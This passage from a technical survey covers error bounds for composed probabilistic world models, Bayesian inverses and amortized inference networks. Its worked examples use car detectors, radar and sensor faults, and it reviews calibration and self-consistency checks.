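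If the reference comes first in the divergence, one can therefore train each component separately on recorded real transitions. Maximising the likelihood of those transitions minimises the sum, and Amico and colleagues train their components on this principle. If the learned system comes first, the average is over the model's own rollouts, and calculating it requires the real world's probabilities for states the model generated.

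The chain rule can give a much better total variation bound than the coupling argument. Suppose the reference tosses a fair coin at each step and the model's coin lands heads with probability 0.51. The total variation distance per step is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.0002 nats. Over 100 steps the divergence adds up to 0.02, so Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation distance by √(0.02/2) = 0.1. Lobel and Parr's example of a model that breaks with probability 0.01 per step has the same total variation distance per step but a KL divergence fifty times larger.

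| Error at each of 100 steps | Coupling bound | KL bound | Actual distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Permanent break with probability 0.01 instead of 0 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

KL divergence is the better tool when a component's probabilities are all slightly off, but it has no advantage when a component is usually right and occasionally completely wrong. In the second row, the divergence would be infinite if the model came first, because the model gives positive probability to failures that have zero probability under the reference.

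The KL divergence for any quantity calculated from a trajectory is at most that of the whole trajectory, and it may be far smaller. For example, if one step overestimates a distance by a metre and the next underestimates it by a metre, the final position is right. Amico and colleagues point out that training each component separately can't take advantage of such cancellations, so they add a final stage that trains all the components together on the program's output.

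### Shared causes of failure

All these bounds assume that the diagram is wired correctly. In the weather example, copying one output gave a different joint distribution from calling the network twice, with a total variation distance of 0.5 between the two. Both diagrams use the same network, so a world model can be badly wrong even when every box matches its reference exactly.

Redundant detectors raise the same problem as running one network twice on the same photograph, but less obviously. Suppose a manufacturer installs two detectors that have different architectures but were trained on the same data, and each misses 5 percent of the people in the lane. Perrone (2022) explains in *Markov Categories and Entropy* that separate boxes in a string diagram have separate sources of noise. If the wire into both boxes carries only the fact that a person is in the lane, the diagram implies that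 both detectors miss the person with probability 0.05² = 0.0025.

But some scenes are harder than others. Suppose one scene in ten is dark and rainy, and in those each detector misses 41 percent of people, compared with 1 percent in the rest. The overall miss rate is still 5 percent. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of scene, the chance of a double miss is

0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01² ≈ 0.017,

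almost seven times the figure from the diagram. In general, if m₁(x) and m₂(x) are the two miss rates in scene x, and m₁ and m₂ are their averages, then

P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + Cov(m₁(x), m₂(x)).

The covariance is positive if the detectors tend to make errors on the same scenes, which is likely if they were trained on the same photographs. It is negative if each detector tends to do well on the scenes where the other fails, which is what a designer of redundant systems wants. Adding a weather wire shared by both detectors corrects the diagram, as it did for the camera and the wheel-speed sensor, but the engineer has to identify every condition that matters.

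Shared training data also make the detectors' errors dependent, even given a full description of the scene. Suppose the engineers think there is a 10 percent chance that the training photographs include too few wheelchair users. If they do, any detector trained on them will miss wheelchair users. The chance that both detectors have this flaw is therefore 10 percent, but a diagram with two independent training sets would imply 1 percent. The correct diagram copies a single dataset wire into both training boxes.

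If two detectors each have a miss rate of 0.05, the chance that at least one misses is at most 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1, however their errors are related. The chance that both miss depends on that relation. It could be anything from 0 to 0.05, and an engineer who knows only the two miss rates would have to carry that whole range through the model. Narrowing the range requires testing both detectors on the same scenes. If their errors were independent, both would miss at a rate of 0.0025, and it would take about 8,000 scenes with people in them to see 20 double misses.

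### A bound for networks combined with rules

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove a composed bound for an image classifier with two parts. A neural network estimates probabilities for attributes of the image, such as the colour, shape and symbol of a traffic sign. A probabilistic circuit, which is a network of sums and products that represents a joint distribution, then gives the probability of each class for each combination of attributes. With attributes a₁ to a_K and class y, the output is

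P(y | x) = Σ_a P(y | a₁, …, a_K) · Π_k P(a_k | x).

People can write the circuit's rules by hand (for example, that a red circle with a slash means "no entry"), or an algorithm can learn them from data.

The theorem bounds the classifier's error by the sum of the errors on the individual attributes plus twice the circuit's error. All errors are total variation distances, and those of the classifier and the attribute network are averaged over images. The factor of two comes from converting the circuit's joint distribution into a conditional one, because the circuit can have errors both in the probability of each combination of attributes and in the class probabilities given that combination.

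The bound is much more useful on some data than on others. Chen and colleagues measured the attribute error of a related model with the same kind of attribute network. It averaged 0.0007 per attribute on German traffic signs, which have four attributes, and 0.176 on celebrity photographs, which have five. If their own classifier has similar errors, the attribute part of the bound is about 0.003 for the signs and 0.88 for the faces, where the bound guarantees almost nothing. The circuit's error is harder to measure because nobody knows the true joint distribution.

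The theorem assumes that the attributes capture all the information in the image about the class, and that they are independent given the image. Chen and colleagues call these assumptions mild, but the second can fail when an image is ambiguous. Suppose snow covers part of a sign that is equally likely to be a red circle or a blue square. A network that is exactly right about each attribute gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to circle. Multiplying the attribute probabilities then gives 0.25 to a red square, which the sign cannot be. The joint distribution is off by 0.5, as in the weather example, even though every attribute error is zero.

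In a follow-up paper, *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, Chen and Zhao (2025) consider an attacker who slightly alters the image. They prove that the class probabilities move no further than the attribute probabilities, so the circuit never makes the attack worse. This follows because no stochastic map can increase the total variation distance between its inputs, although they find the result surprising. An ordinary linear layer isn't a stochastic map and can amplify a difference. The result limits only how much the answer changes, so it would also hold for a circuit with wrong rules.

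### A bound for learning graphical models

A diagram can also reduce the amount of data needed to learn a model. In *Fast Wasserstein rates for estimating probability distributions of probabilistic graphical models*, Bartl and Eckstein (2026) study how fast the Wasserstein error of the best estimate shrinks as the number of samples n grows, given a graph in which each variable depends directly on only a few others, its parents. For a general distribution in d ≥ 3 dimensions, the rate is n^(−1/d).

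One example in the paper is a tree of seven two-dimensional variables, so d = 14. If the conditional distribution of each variable is Lipschitz in its parents, the rate improves to n^(−1/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. The 4 is the combined dimension of a variable and its parent. Halving the error then takes about 16 times as much data instead of 16,384 times.

Bartl and Eckstein prove that knowing the graph alone doesn't improve the rate for trees and chains. Without the Lipschitz condition it remains n^(−1/d), because there is a distribution that fits the graph arbitrarily close to any given distribution. Their faster rate also requires that every variable is observed and that any two parents of the same variable are directly connected. Missing connections can be added, but that may slow the rate. The faster rate describes how much data an estimator needs and doesn't bound the error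 of an already trained network.

### Whether categorical notation adds anything

A sceptic could object that Markov categories contribute nothing to these inequalities. Couplings, the chain rule and Lipschitz recursions are all older than the notation. Lobel and Parr prove the best possible bound with ordinary matrices, so using diagrams could not improve it. Bartl and Eckstein's result also supports the objection, since the structure of the graph did not help until they added a numerical condition.

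The usual reply is that string diagrams show which independence assumptions an inequality needs. Writing the probability of a double miss as m₁m₂ doesn't show why the two miss probabilities can be multiplied. In a string diagram, the multiplication appears as two separate boxes, and a reader can ask whether a wire for the weather or the training data should run into both.

Perrone also gives a general bound. He defines the distance between two stochastic maps as the largest distance between their outputs over all inputs, and requires errors to add up at most linearly when maps run in sequence or in parallel. When both conditions hold, the distance between any two diagrams with the same wiring is at most the sum of the distances between their corresponding boxes. He proves that total variation and KL divergence meet the conditions, and that the Tsallis divergences generally don't. With this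 bound, nobody has to prove a new theorem for every diagram, but because it uses the largest distance over all inputs, it has the same weakness on rare regions as the coupling bound.

Lobbia, Różowski and colleagues (2024) go further in *Quantitative Monoidal Algebra*, which ARIA's programme supported. They give rules for rewriting diagrams of finite probability tables and prove that the rules are complete, meaning that if two tables are within total variation distance ε, the rules alone are enough to derive that fact. A computer could in principle check every step of the derivation. They also remark that quantitative work with string diagrams has so far been very limited.

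The diagrams in their paper are also easy to misread, because two boxes side by side represent alternatives, only one of which runs, whereas in most of the diagrams discussed so far both boxes run. The distance for a pair of alternatives is the larger of the two individual distances. If each box has an error of 0.1, the error for the pair is at most 0.1 when only one box runs but can reach 0.19 when both do.

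The reply seems right but modest. A Bayesian network or a carefully written probability formula can record the same independence claims, so the main advantages of categories are general theorems and machine-checkable proofs.

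## Conditioning and exact Bayesian inverses

The error bounds above apply to a model that runs forwards, from causes to observations. To estimate whether someone is in the lane after the detector has given its report, an engineer has to run the model in the other direction. This takes a prior, a distribution over causes before the observation. Suppose a person is in the lane in one scene out of ten. Multiplying each row of the detector's table by the probability of that scene gives the joint distribution:

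| Actual scene | Report "person" | Report "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Person in lane | 0.095 | 0.005 |
| Lane empty | 0.018 | 0.882 |
| Total | 0.113 | 0.887 |

Dividing each column by its total gives a second table, which goes from reports to scenes:

| Report | Person in lane | Lane empty |
|---|---|---|
| "person" | 0.841 | 0.159 |
| "clear" | 0.006 | 0.994 |

Each row sums to 1, so this is also a stochastic map. It is the Bayesian inverse of the detector at this prior. The same detector has a different inverse on a motorway, where a person might be in the lane in one scene out of a thousand. There, a report of "person" means only a 4.5 percent chance that someone is in the lane.

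In general, let f be a stochastic map from causes x to observations y, and let p be the prior. Running f on causes drawn from p gives each observation a total probability q(y), and q is called the prior pushed forward through f. A Bayesian inverse is any stochastic map f†ₚ that satisfies

p(x) · f(y | x) = q(y) · f†ₚ(x | y), for all x and y.

Drawing a cause and then an observation gives the same joint distribution as drawing an observation from q and then a cause from the inverse. Braithwaite, Hedges and Smithe write this equation as a string diagram in *The Compositional Structure of Bayesian Inference* (2023), so that the definition makes sense in any Markov category.

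### Observations with probability zero

If q(y) is zero, both sides of the equation are zero whatever the inverse returns for y. Braithwaite and colleagues prove that any two inverses of the same map at the same prior agree except on a set of observations with total probability zero, where the definition allows any answer.

Suppose a car sends one copy of the detector's report to the controller and another to a crash recorder. The world model represents this as a forked wire, so in the model the two copies always match. After a crash, an investigator finds "clear" in the controller's memory and "person" in the recorder, because a memory fault changed one of them. The model gives this pair probability zero, so an inverse can return either "person in lane" or "lane empty" with certainty and still satisfy the definition. In practice, the answer depends on how a programmer handled zero divided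 by zero, and a proof based on the defining equation doesn't cover this case.

Braithwaite and colleagues remove the ambiguity by restricting the inverse to observations possible under the prior, and prove that the restricted inverse is unique. They hope that a programming language could use this to reject programs that condition on impossible observations. But rejecting the program would leave the mismatched pair in the car's memory, and someone would still have to decide what to conclude from it.

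The alternative is to include faults in the model. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of corruption, the mismatch has positive probability and the inverse is unique at the mismatch. The probability that the detector really reported a person is then about 0.11. If the controller's copy is ten times as likely to be corrupted as the recorder's, that probability is about 0.56. The answer is well defined, but it depends on fault rates that may be guesses.

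When measurements are continuous, any exact reading usually has probability zero. *Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (Stein and Staton, 2023) gives the example of a quantity with a normal prior of mean 50 and standard deviation 10, measured by an instrument with a standard deviation of 5. A program that simulated the instrument and kept only the runs with a reading of exactly 40 would discard every run. The posterior after a reading of 40 is nevertheless normal with mean 42 and standard deviation about 4.5. This answer is unambiguous because it is the only one that makes the posterior vary continuously with the reading.

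Even then, one has to specify which quantity was measured. Suppose X and Y are independent standard normal variables, and they turn out to be equal. If we learn this by measuring X − Y as 0, the variance of X becomes 1/2. If we measure X/Y as 1 instead, the variance stays at 1, because a ratio close to 1 allows a wider gap between X and Y when both are large. This is a version of Borel's paradox. Stein and Staton's language has separate commands for conditioning on two expressions being equal and for testing whether they are equal.

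### The chain rule for inverses

If a model consists of a map f followed by a map g, one can invert each separately and then compose the inverses in reverse order:

(g ∘ f)†ₚ = f†ₚ ∘ g†_q, where q is the prior pushed forward through f.

Smithe (2022), in *Compositional Active Inference I*, proves this rule, again up to observations of probability zero. For example, suppose a driver behind the car can see only whether its brake lights come on. The car brakes whenever the detector reports a person, and it brakes for other reasons in 10 percent of the cases where the report is "clear". To work out the chance that someone is in the lane when the lights come on:

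1. Push the prior forward through the detector. The report is "person" with probability 0.113 and "clear" with probability 0.887.
2. Invert the braking step at that distribution. The lights come on with probability 0.113 + 0.887 × 0.1 ≈ 0.202, so the chance that the report was "person" is 0.113/0.202 ≈ 0.56.
3. Invert the detector at the original prior, which gives the table above.
4. Compose the two inverses: 0.56 × 0.841 + 0.44 × 0.006 ≈ 0.47.

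Applying Bayes' rule to the whole model at once gives the same answer.

The prior in step 2 is easy to get wrong. Suppose an engineer uses a library's inverse of the braking step, which was computed for equal numbers of "person" and "clear" reports. The chance that the report was "person" then comes out as 0.91 instead of 0.56, and the final answer as 0.76 instead of 0.47. The inverse's dependence on the prior also limits how modular inversion can be. Retraining the detector changes the distribution of reports, so the engineer has to recompute the inverse of every later component, even if those components have not changed.

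In a post for the CyberCat Institute, Hedges compares the rule to backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in neural networks. Backpropagation also goes through the components in reverse order, and it evaluates each derivative at the point the forward computation reached. Hedges conjectured the rule in 2019, and Smithe proved it a few months later. Hedges thinks a few people already knew it, though he and Smithe could not find it written down in one place. He had assumed that probabilistic programming languages already worked this way, but found that they treat a program as a single block.

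Inverting side-by-side components separately is correct if their inputs are independent under the prior. If snow affects both the camera and the wheel-speed sensor, a strange reading from one is evidence about the other, and two separate inverses would leave out that evidence.

### Rare observations magnify errors

Suppose a radar returns an echo in 1 percent of scenes. In the reference model every echo comes from a person. In the learned model half of the echoes come from drain covers:

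| Model | Echo, person | Echo, no person | No echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Learned | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

The total variation distance between the two joint distributions is only 0.005, but after an echo, the reference model assigns probability 1 to a person and the learned model assigns 0.5.

In general, if two joint distributions P and Q are within distance d, their conditional distributions given an event E can differ by as much as d/p, where p is the larger of P(E) and Q(E). They can't differ by more. Suppose P gives E the larger probability. Then for any event F inside E,

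P(F)/P(E) − Q(F)/Q(E) ≤ (P(F) − Q(F))/P(E) ≤ d/p.

The first step holds because replacing Q(E) with the larger P(E) makes the subtracted term smaller. Applying the inequality to the rest of E bounds the difference in the other direction. *DNF Learning via Locally Mixing Random Walks* (2025) proves a similar bound of 2d/p. When p is no larger than d, the bound is at least 1, so it guarantees nothing. *Independent Process Approximations for Random Combinatorial Structures* (2013) likewise concludes that an approximation remains useful after conditioning only if the event's probability is large compared with the original error.

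According to *Bayesian Networks, Total Variation and Robustness* (2018), d is at most the error in the prior plus the worst-case error of the stochastic map, so the errors add as they do in the bounds without conditioning.

Detailed observations make p extremely small. If a detector gives a hundred reports, and each is about equally likely to be "person" or "clear" given the earlier ones, any particular record has probability of about 10⁻³⁰. No realistic d is small enough to make d/p useful for such a record.

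### The average over observations

Large posterior errors can't be common, however, because the joint distributions differ by only d in total. Averaged over the observations that the reference model produces, the posterior error is at most 2d:

Σ_y P(y) · TV( P(· | y), Q(· | y) ) ≤ 2d.

The proof uses a hybrid distribution H that draws the observation from P and then the cause from Q's posterior. P and H give each observation the same probability, so the distance between them is the average on the left. H and Q have the same posteriors and differ only in the probability of each observation, so the distance between them is at most d. By the triangle inequality, P and H are within 2d of each other.

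If each observation has the same probability under both models, H equals Q and the average is exactly d. In the radar example it is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. *A note on Sarnak processes* (2024) proves the special case in which cause and observation are independent under Q. The average can approach 2d when the learned model connects a rare cause to the wrong one of two common observations. Suppose two cameras each trigger about half the time, and a person is present in 1 percent of scenes. If the person always triggers the left camera in the reference model and the right camera in the learned one, d is 0.01 and the average posterior error is 0.0198.

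The average is enough for a claim about overall risk. If a controller chooses an action after each observation, and the engineers calculate its chance of a collision from the learned posteriors, their total is wrong by at most 2d. A claim about a particular kind of observation needs the d/p bound. For example, to show that the calculated risk is within 0.1 of the true risk whenever the radar returns an echo, the engineers would need d to be at most 0.001. For a warning that occurs once in a million scenes, they would need d to be at most 10⁻⁷.

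Many claims about emergencies are of this second kind, because emergencies are rare. The average error can be 0.005 even if the posterior is wrong by one half every time there is an echo. Like other average errors, this average no longer holds if an attacker or a planner makes the rare case common.

Bounding ratios instead of differences avoids the problem. If every joint probability in the learned model is within a factor of 1.05 of the reference, every posterior probability is within a factor of 1.05², or about 1.10, however rare the observation. The learned radar model doesn't meet this condition because it gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability in the reference. But someone has to establish the ratio for every outcome, which usually requires explicit densities. Samples can't establish it for events too rare to appear in them.

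### When no program can compute the posterior

The examples so far assume that one can calculate the exact posterior. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, prove that no general algorithm can do this, even with unlimited time. They call a distribution computable if a program with access to coin flips can sample from it to any desired accuracy. They construct a computable joint distribution of two variables for which no program can compute the distribution of one given the other.

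The construction uses the halting problem: no program can decide for every program whether it eventually stops. All programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the sampler picks program n with probability (4/5) · 5⁻ⁿ. It then generates a number X between 0 and 1, one binary digit at a time, while running the chosen program for one step per digit. The digits are fair coin flips, except that when the program stops, the sampler draws one digit that is 0 with probability 2/3. The sampler can always produce the next digit of X, because this requires only one more step of the program.

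The posterior over which program the sampler picked, given an observed X, depends on the density of X under each program. If program n never stops, this density is 1 everywhere. If it does stop, the density is 4/3 or 2/3, depending on the digit at the biased position. The normalising constant in Bayes' rule is the sum of these densities, weighted by the prior. When this constant is multiplied by 15/4 and written in base 5, the digit for program n is 3 if the program never stops, and 2 or 4 if it does. Anyone who could compute the posterior could therefore compute this constant and solve the halting problem.

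The example is artificial, but *An Application of Computable Distributions to the Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2018) expresses it as a short probabilistic program. A modelling language that allows every computable distribution therefore can't support conditioning on every observation.

A more basic obstacle is that an approximation to the joint distribution, however good, doesn't by itself determine the posterior at a single point. Ackerman and colleagues show that one can produce any chosen posterior at a particular exact reading by changing the joint distribution by an arbitrarily small amount, adding a tiny probability of that reading together with the desired causes. This resembles the radar example with p close to zero. *On computability and disintegration* (2015) shows that even when there is a unique continuous posterior, finding it is in general exactly as hard as finding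 the limit of a convergent sequence without knowing how fast it converges.

### What noise restores

Posteriors are computable under conditions that many practical models meet. If the observations are discrete and each has positive probability, a program can run the model repeatedly and keep the runs that reproduce the observation. For continuous observations, a bounded, computable density for the observation given its cause is enough, because Bayes' rule then applies directly. Ackerman and colleagues show that independent measurement noise gives such a density. If a sensor reads u + E, where u is the true value and the noise E has a bounded, computable density, the density of a reading x given u is the noise density at x − u.

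The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a world model whose sensors have Gaussian noise of known size. This holds even if the true values come from a learned component without a density, such as a GAN, because the noise gives the reading a density. But the noise has to be part of the sensor model, and an engineer who adds it only to make the calculation possible gets the posterior of a different model. Reducing the added noise may bring that posterior closer to the original model's, but Ackerman and colleagues point out that no program can determine in general how little noise is enough for a given accuracy.

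Real hardware stores numbers as finite strings of bits, so for a model that always finishes running, the obstacle to exact conditioning is time, as it was for computing a sampler's output probabilities. If an observation has probability p, keeping only the runs that reproduce it takes an average of 1/p runs for each one kept. A hundred sensor readings that each match independently one time in ten would take 10¹⁰⁰ runs. Ackerman and colleagues also note that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some simple finite models have posteriors that no efficient program can sample from. Engineers therefore usually use an approximate inverse, such as a trained network.

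## Amortized inference networks as approximate Bayesian inverses

An amortized inference network is a neural network that approximates a Bayesian inverse. It takes an observation y and returns a distribution q(x | y) over causes x, which should be close to the exact posterior p(x | y). "Amortized" means that engineers train the network once and can then query it for any number of observations, with little computation for each. The two main ways to train such a network lead to different errors.

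### Two training schemes

A variational encoder, such as the one in a VAE, learns from a collection of observations. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take an observation y from the training data.
2. Run the encoder to get q(x | y), and draw a cause x from it.
3. Compute log p(x) + log p(y | x) − log q(x | y).
4. Adjust the weights to make this number larger on average.

The average of step 3 over the draws is the VAE's lower bound on log p(y), called the evidence lower bound (ELBO). If the forward model is fixed, log p(y) is fixed too, so training the encoder to raise the bound reduces the gap between the two, which equals KL(q(x | y) ‖ p(x | y)). In a VAE, the forward model trains at the same time, so raising the bound can also change the forward model into one whose posterior is easier to approximate.

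Step 3 needs densities for the prior and the forward model. Neural posterior estimation works even if the forward model is only a sampler:

1. Draw a cause x from the prior.
2. Run the forward model on x to get a simulated observation y.
3. Compute log q(x | y).
4. Adjust the weights to make this number larger on average.

This is the most common use of the software library described in *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026). The average in step 3 is largest when q is the exact posterior. Otherwise it falls short of that maximum by the average KL divergence, with the two distributions in the opposite order.

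| | Variational encoder | Neural posterior estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence minimised | KL(q ‖ p) | KL(p ‖ q) |
| Averaged over | Observations in the training data | Observations simulated from the model |
| Needs from the forward model | Explicit densities | A sampler |

The order of the distributions in the KL divergence matters when the network can't represent the exact posterior. Suppose a radar echo fits a person three metres to the left of the car's path or three metres to the right equally well, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres on each side, and the network can return only a single normal distribution. A variational encoder fits one side and gives the other almost no probability, because KL(q ‖ p) heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has almost none. Neural posterior estimation instead matches the overall mean and variance, which gives a mean of 0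 and a standard deviation of about 3 metres. It therefore puts a 26 percent chance on a person being within one metre of the path, where the exact posterior probability is almost zero.

Variational encoders also tend to be overconfident when the posterior has only one peak. If two unknown quantities have a posterior correlation of 0.9 and the encoder treats them as independent, it returns less than half the correct standard deviation for each. Its 95 percent intervals then contain the true value only 61 percent of the time.

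An inference network's accuracy also depends on how common an observation is in training. In neural posterior estimation, an observation that the model generates once in a million runs has almost no effect on training, so the network's approximate posterior for it could be arbitrarily inaccurate. A variational encoder has the same problem with observations that are rare in its training data.

### The family and the shared network

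Some of a network's error comes from the family of distributions it can return. No normal distribution fits the two-sided radar posterior, however good the training. The rest comes from using one set of weights for every observation. For a given y, let q* be the member of the family that is closest to the posterior. The first kind of error is KL(q* ‖ p), and the second, often called the amortization gap, is

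KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p).

Suppose the exact posterior for a person's position is normal, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in clear weather and 1 metre in fog, and half of the scenes are foggy. Restricting the network's output to normal distributions then adds no error. But if the network is too small to distinguish fog from clear weather, it returns the same standard deviation for every scene. Training it as a variational encoder would give 0.63 metres, with an average error of 0.11 nats, all of it from using one standard deviation for both kinds of scene. Neural posterior estimation would give 0.79 metres.

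An engineer can estimate the amortization gap of a variational encoder by optimising q separately for one observation and measuring how much the ELBO rises. A more flexible variational family, such as normalizing flows, reduces the error that comes from q being too simple to match the posterior, but it doesn't help a network that can't recognise a relevant feature of the observation, such as fog.

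### Losses for composed inverses

*AutoBayes* (St Clere Smithe and Perin, 2025) uses Bayesian lenses to extend the chain rule for exact inverses to approximate ones. A Bayesian lens pairs a forward map with a function that takes a prior and returns a map from observations back to causes. This backward map can be an exact inverse or a trained network. When forward maps are composed in sequence, their backward maps compose in the same way as exact inverses, so the composite has the right structure even if its networks are inaccurate.

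A statistical game adds a loss to each lens. In the standard case, the loss is the average negative log probability of the sampled values under the forward model, minus the entropy of the approximate posterior. With the prior included as a component of its own, the total is the variational free energy, which is the ELBO with its sign reversed. St Clere Smithe and Perin prove that the loss F of the composite, at prior π and observation z, is

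F(π, z) = E_y[ F_c(π, y) ] + F_d(π′, z),

where π′ is the prior pushed forward through c, and y is an intermediate value drawn from d's backward map. Engineers can therefore assemble the loss of a large model from its parts instead of deriving it by hand.

The KL divergence from the exact posterior follows the same rule. If d's backward map has an error of 0.02 nats, and c's has an average error of 0.03 nats on the values that d's produces, the composite error is 0.05 nats. This is the error for the joint distribution of causes and intermediate values. St Clere Smithe (2023), in *Approximate Inference via Fibrations of Statistical Games*, points out that the equation generally fails once one sums over the intermediate values. Summing cannot increase the divergence, so 0.05 nats is still an upper bound for the causes alone.

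The parts still depend on each other despite the theorem. Changing the forward map c changes the prior that d's backward map receives, and changing d's backward map changes the values that reach c's. St Clere Smithe and Perin claim that optimising a complex model reduces to optimising its parts, but note that the parts' gradients don't generally combine into the gradient of the whole. Inverting side-by-side components separately still ignores any correlation between their inputs, and the mutual information between the inputs measures the resulting loss. Pushing priors forward also takes about as much computation as exact inversion, so it needs approximations too. St Clere Smithe and Perin leave the implementation to future work, so there is no experimental evidence yet on how well this works with large networks.

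A network that is accurate under one prior can be badly wrong under another. For example, a network might learn the detector's exact inverse for streets where one scene in ten has a person in the lane. After a report of "person", it correctly returns a probability of 0.841. On the motorway from the previous section, the correct probability is 0.045, but the network still returns 0.841, an error of 2.2 nats. Retraining an earlier component can cause the same kind of error.

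Kühmichel and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which the prior becomes an input to the network. During training, the engineer varies a setting of the prior, such as its width, and gives the network that value along with the observation. The network can then approximate the posterior for any setting in the range it was trained on, but a prior of a different shape is still outside its training.

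### Checks and the wrong posteriors that pass them

To test a network with simulation-based calibration, the tester draws a cause from the prior, simulates an observation from it, takes, say, 99 posterior samples from the network, and records where the true cause ranks among them. If the posterior is exact, every rank is equally likely. Kühmichel and colleagues note that the test usually requires hundreds of simulated datasets. This is slow with conventional methods but needs very little computation with an amortized network. They also warn that the test can reveal a miscalibrated posterior, but passing it doesn't show that the posterior is correct.

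A network that ignores the observation and always returns the prior passes the calibration test, because the true cause and the network's samples come from the same distribution. A network that returns the exact posterior given only part of the data, such as one sensor out of two, also passes. Ranking causes by how probable they make the observation would detect both failures, since the true cause tends to score higher than samples that ignore some or all of the evidence, but this requires a density for the forward model.

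Coverage tests measure how often the network's 95 percent intervals contain the true value. A network that always returns the prior passes these tests too. A network can also pass if its intervals are too wide in some conditions and too narrow in others. In the fog example, the network that always returns a standard deviation of 0.79 metres has intervals that contain the true position 99.8 percent of the time in clear weather and 88 percent of the time in fog. The average is about 94 percent, which a test with a few hundred scenes could easily fail to distinguish from 95 percent. Testing foggy scenes separately would reveal the problem, but only if the tester thinks to separate them.

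Ordinary training can produce a network whose estimated posterior is close to the prior. Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, trained a network to estimate population parameters in a model of human decisions. For one variance, the network's 95 percent intervals contained the true value in 96 of 100 simulated datasets. But its typical error was 0.96 prior standard deviations, only slightly smaller than if it had ignored the data.

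Self-consistency losses use the fact that, by Bayes' rule, p(x) · p(y | x) / p(x | y) equals p(y), which is the same for every x. When the network's q(x | y) replaces the exact posterior, the ratio varies wherever the network is wrong. The loss is the variance of the ratio's logarithm over several values of x. Engineers can compute it without knowing the true cause, so they can use real observations as well as simulated ones.

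A posterior network that returns the prior fails this test if the forward model's density is known, because the ratio is then p(y | x), which depends on x. It can pass if a second network has learned that density and also ignores x. Kucharský, Mishra and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* that a zero loss no longer guarantees the right posterior when both densities are learned. They therefore use the loss to adjust only the posterior network.

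Even with an exact density, a network that misses half of the posterior can still pass the check. In the radar example, if a network matches the right-hand peak perfectly but omits the left-hand one, the ratio is constant everywhere on the right. Kucharský and colleagues draw the test values of x from the network's own posterior, so in this case they would almost never test a value on the left. Drawing the test values from a wider distribution could expose the missing peak.

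### Overconfidence and misspecified models

Shared networks can become overconfident as the range of cases grows. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, trained two kinds of network to estimate 20 regression coefficients from 10 to 30 data points. Each test case used one of K possible sets of coefficients. The table shows how often nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value:

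| Possible sets of coefficients | Deep Sets | Set Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.0% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 92.8% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 31.5% | 62.3% |

These networks were trained to minimise squared error, so the result may not carry over to networks trained to return whole posteriors. In the same study, coverage did stay above 95 percent when the noise was skewed or had several peaks, although the Set Transformer's squared error nearly doubled in the worst case.

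Amortized networks have a particular problem when the model is misspecified, meaning that it couldn't have generated the real data. Kühmichel and colleagues compare these networks with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard family of methods that explores the posterior in many small random steps. An MCMC run that converges gives the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model is wrong, but a network that receives data unlike the simulations it was trained on may return something that isn't the posterior of any model. To detect this, one can check whether the network's internal summary of the real data resembles its summaries of simulated data.

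Self-consistency training can help when data fall outside the range of the simulations. Kucharský and colleagues tested networks on data centred far from their simulations. When the forward model's density was known exactly, additional training on 32 unlabelled datasets from the new region made the networks' estimates of p(y) nearly perfect there. A small error remained for data even further away. When the density was also learned, the improvement was inconsistent. These were simple normal models, and real applications are likely to be harder.

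Mishra, Kucharský and Bürkner (2026), in *Unsupervised Continual Learning for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, found that such training could also make a network forget earlier datasets when it was updated on one real dataset after another. Keeping a small store of old observations, or penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier datasets, reduced the forgetting. With either method, the updated network is a new stochastic map, so the old calibration tests don't apply to it.

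### Correcting a network by sampling

If the model and the network both have explicit densities, an engineer can use the network only to make guesses and correct them with Bayes' rule. Importance sampling draws causes from q(x | y) and gives each a weight of

w(x) = p(x) · p(y | x) / q(x | y).

Suppose the detector reports "person" on the street and a poor network assigns probability 0.5 to each scene. The weights are 0.1 × 0.95 / 0.5 = 0.19 for "person in lane" and 0.9 × 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.036 for "lane empty". The weighted share of "person in lane" is 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.036) = 0.841, which matches the exact posterior. However, sampling is less efficient, since 100 weighted draws here are about as accurate as 68 draws from the exact posterior.

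This loss compounds in large models because the efficiencies of independent variables multiply. With 100 such variables at 68 percent each, the combined efficiency is about 10⁻¹⁷, and a single draw usually carries almost all the weight. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces the problem when observations arrive one at a time. It keeps a population of guesses, weights them after each observation, copies the ones with high weights and drops the others. The answer approaches the exact posterior as the population grows.

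The Metropolis correction, which many MCMC methods use, turns the network's guesses into a chain. From the current cause x, the network proposes a new cause x′, and the chain moves there with probability min(1, w(x′)/w(x)). In the example, the chain always accepts a move from "lane empty" to "person in lane", but accepts the reverse move only 19 percent of the time. In the long run, it is at "person in lane" 84.1 percent of the time.

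None of these methods can find a cause that the network never proposes. If the network leaves out the person on the left, all the weights on the right are equal, and the draws look perfectly efficient. The self-consistency loss is the variance of log w, so the check misses the same causes as the correction. The guarantee requires absolute continuity, meaning that every set of causes with positive posterior probability also has positive probability under the network.

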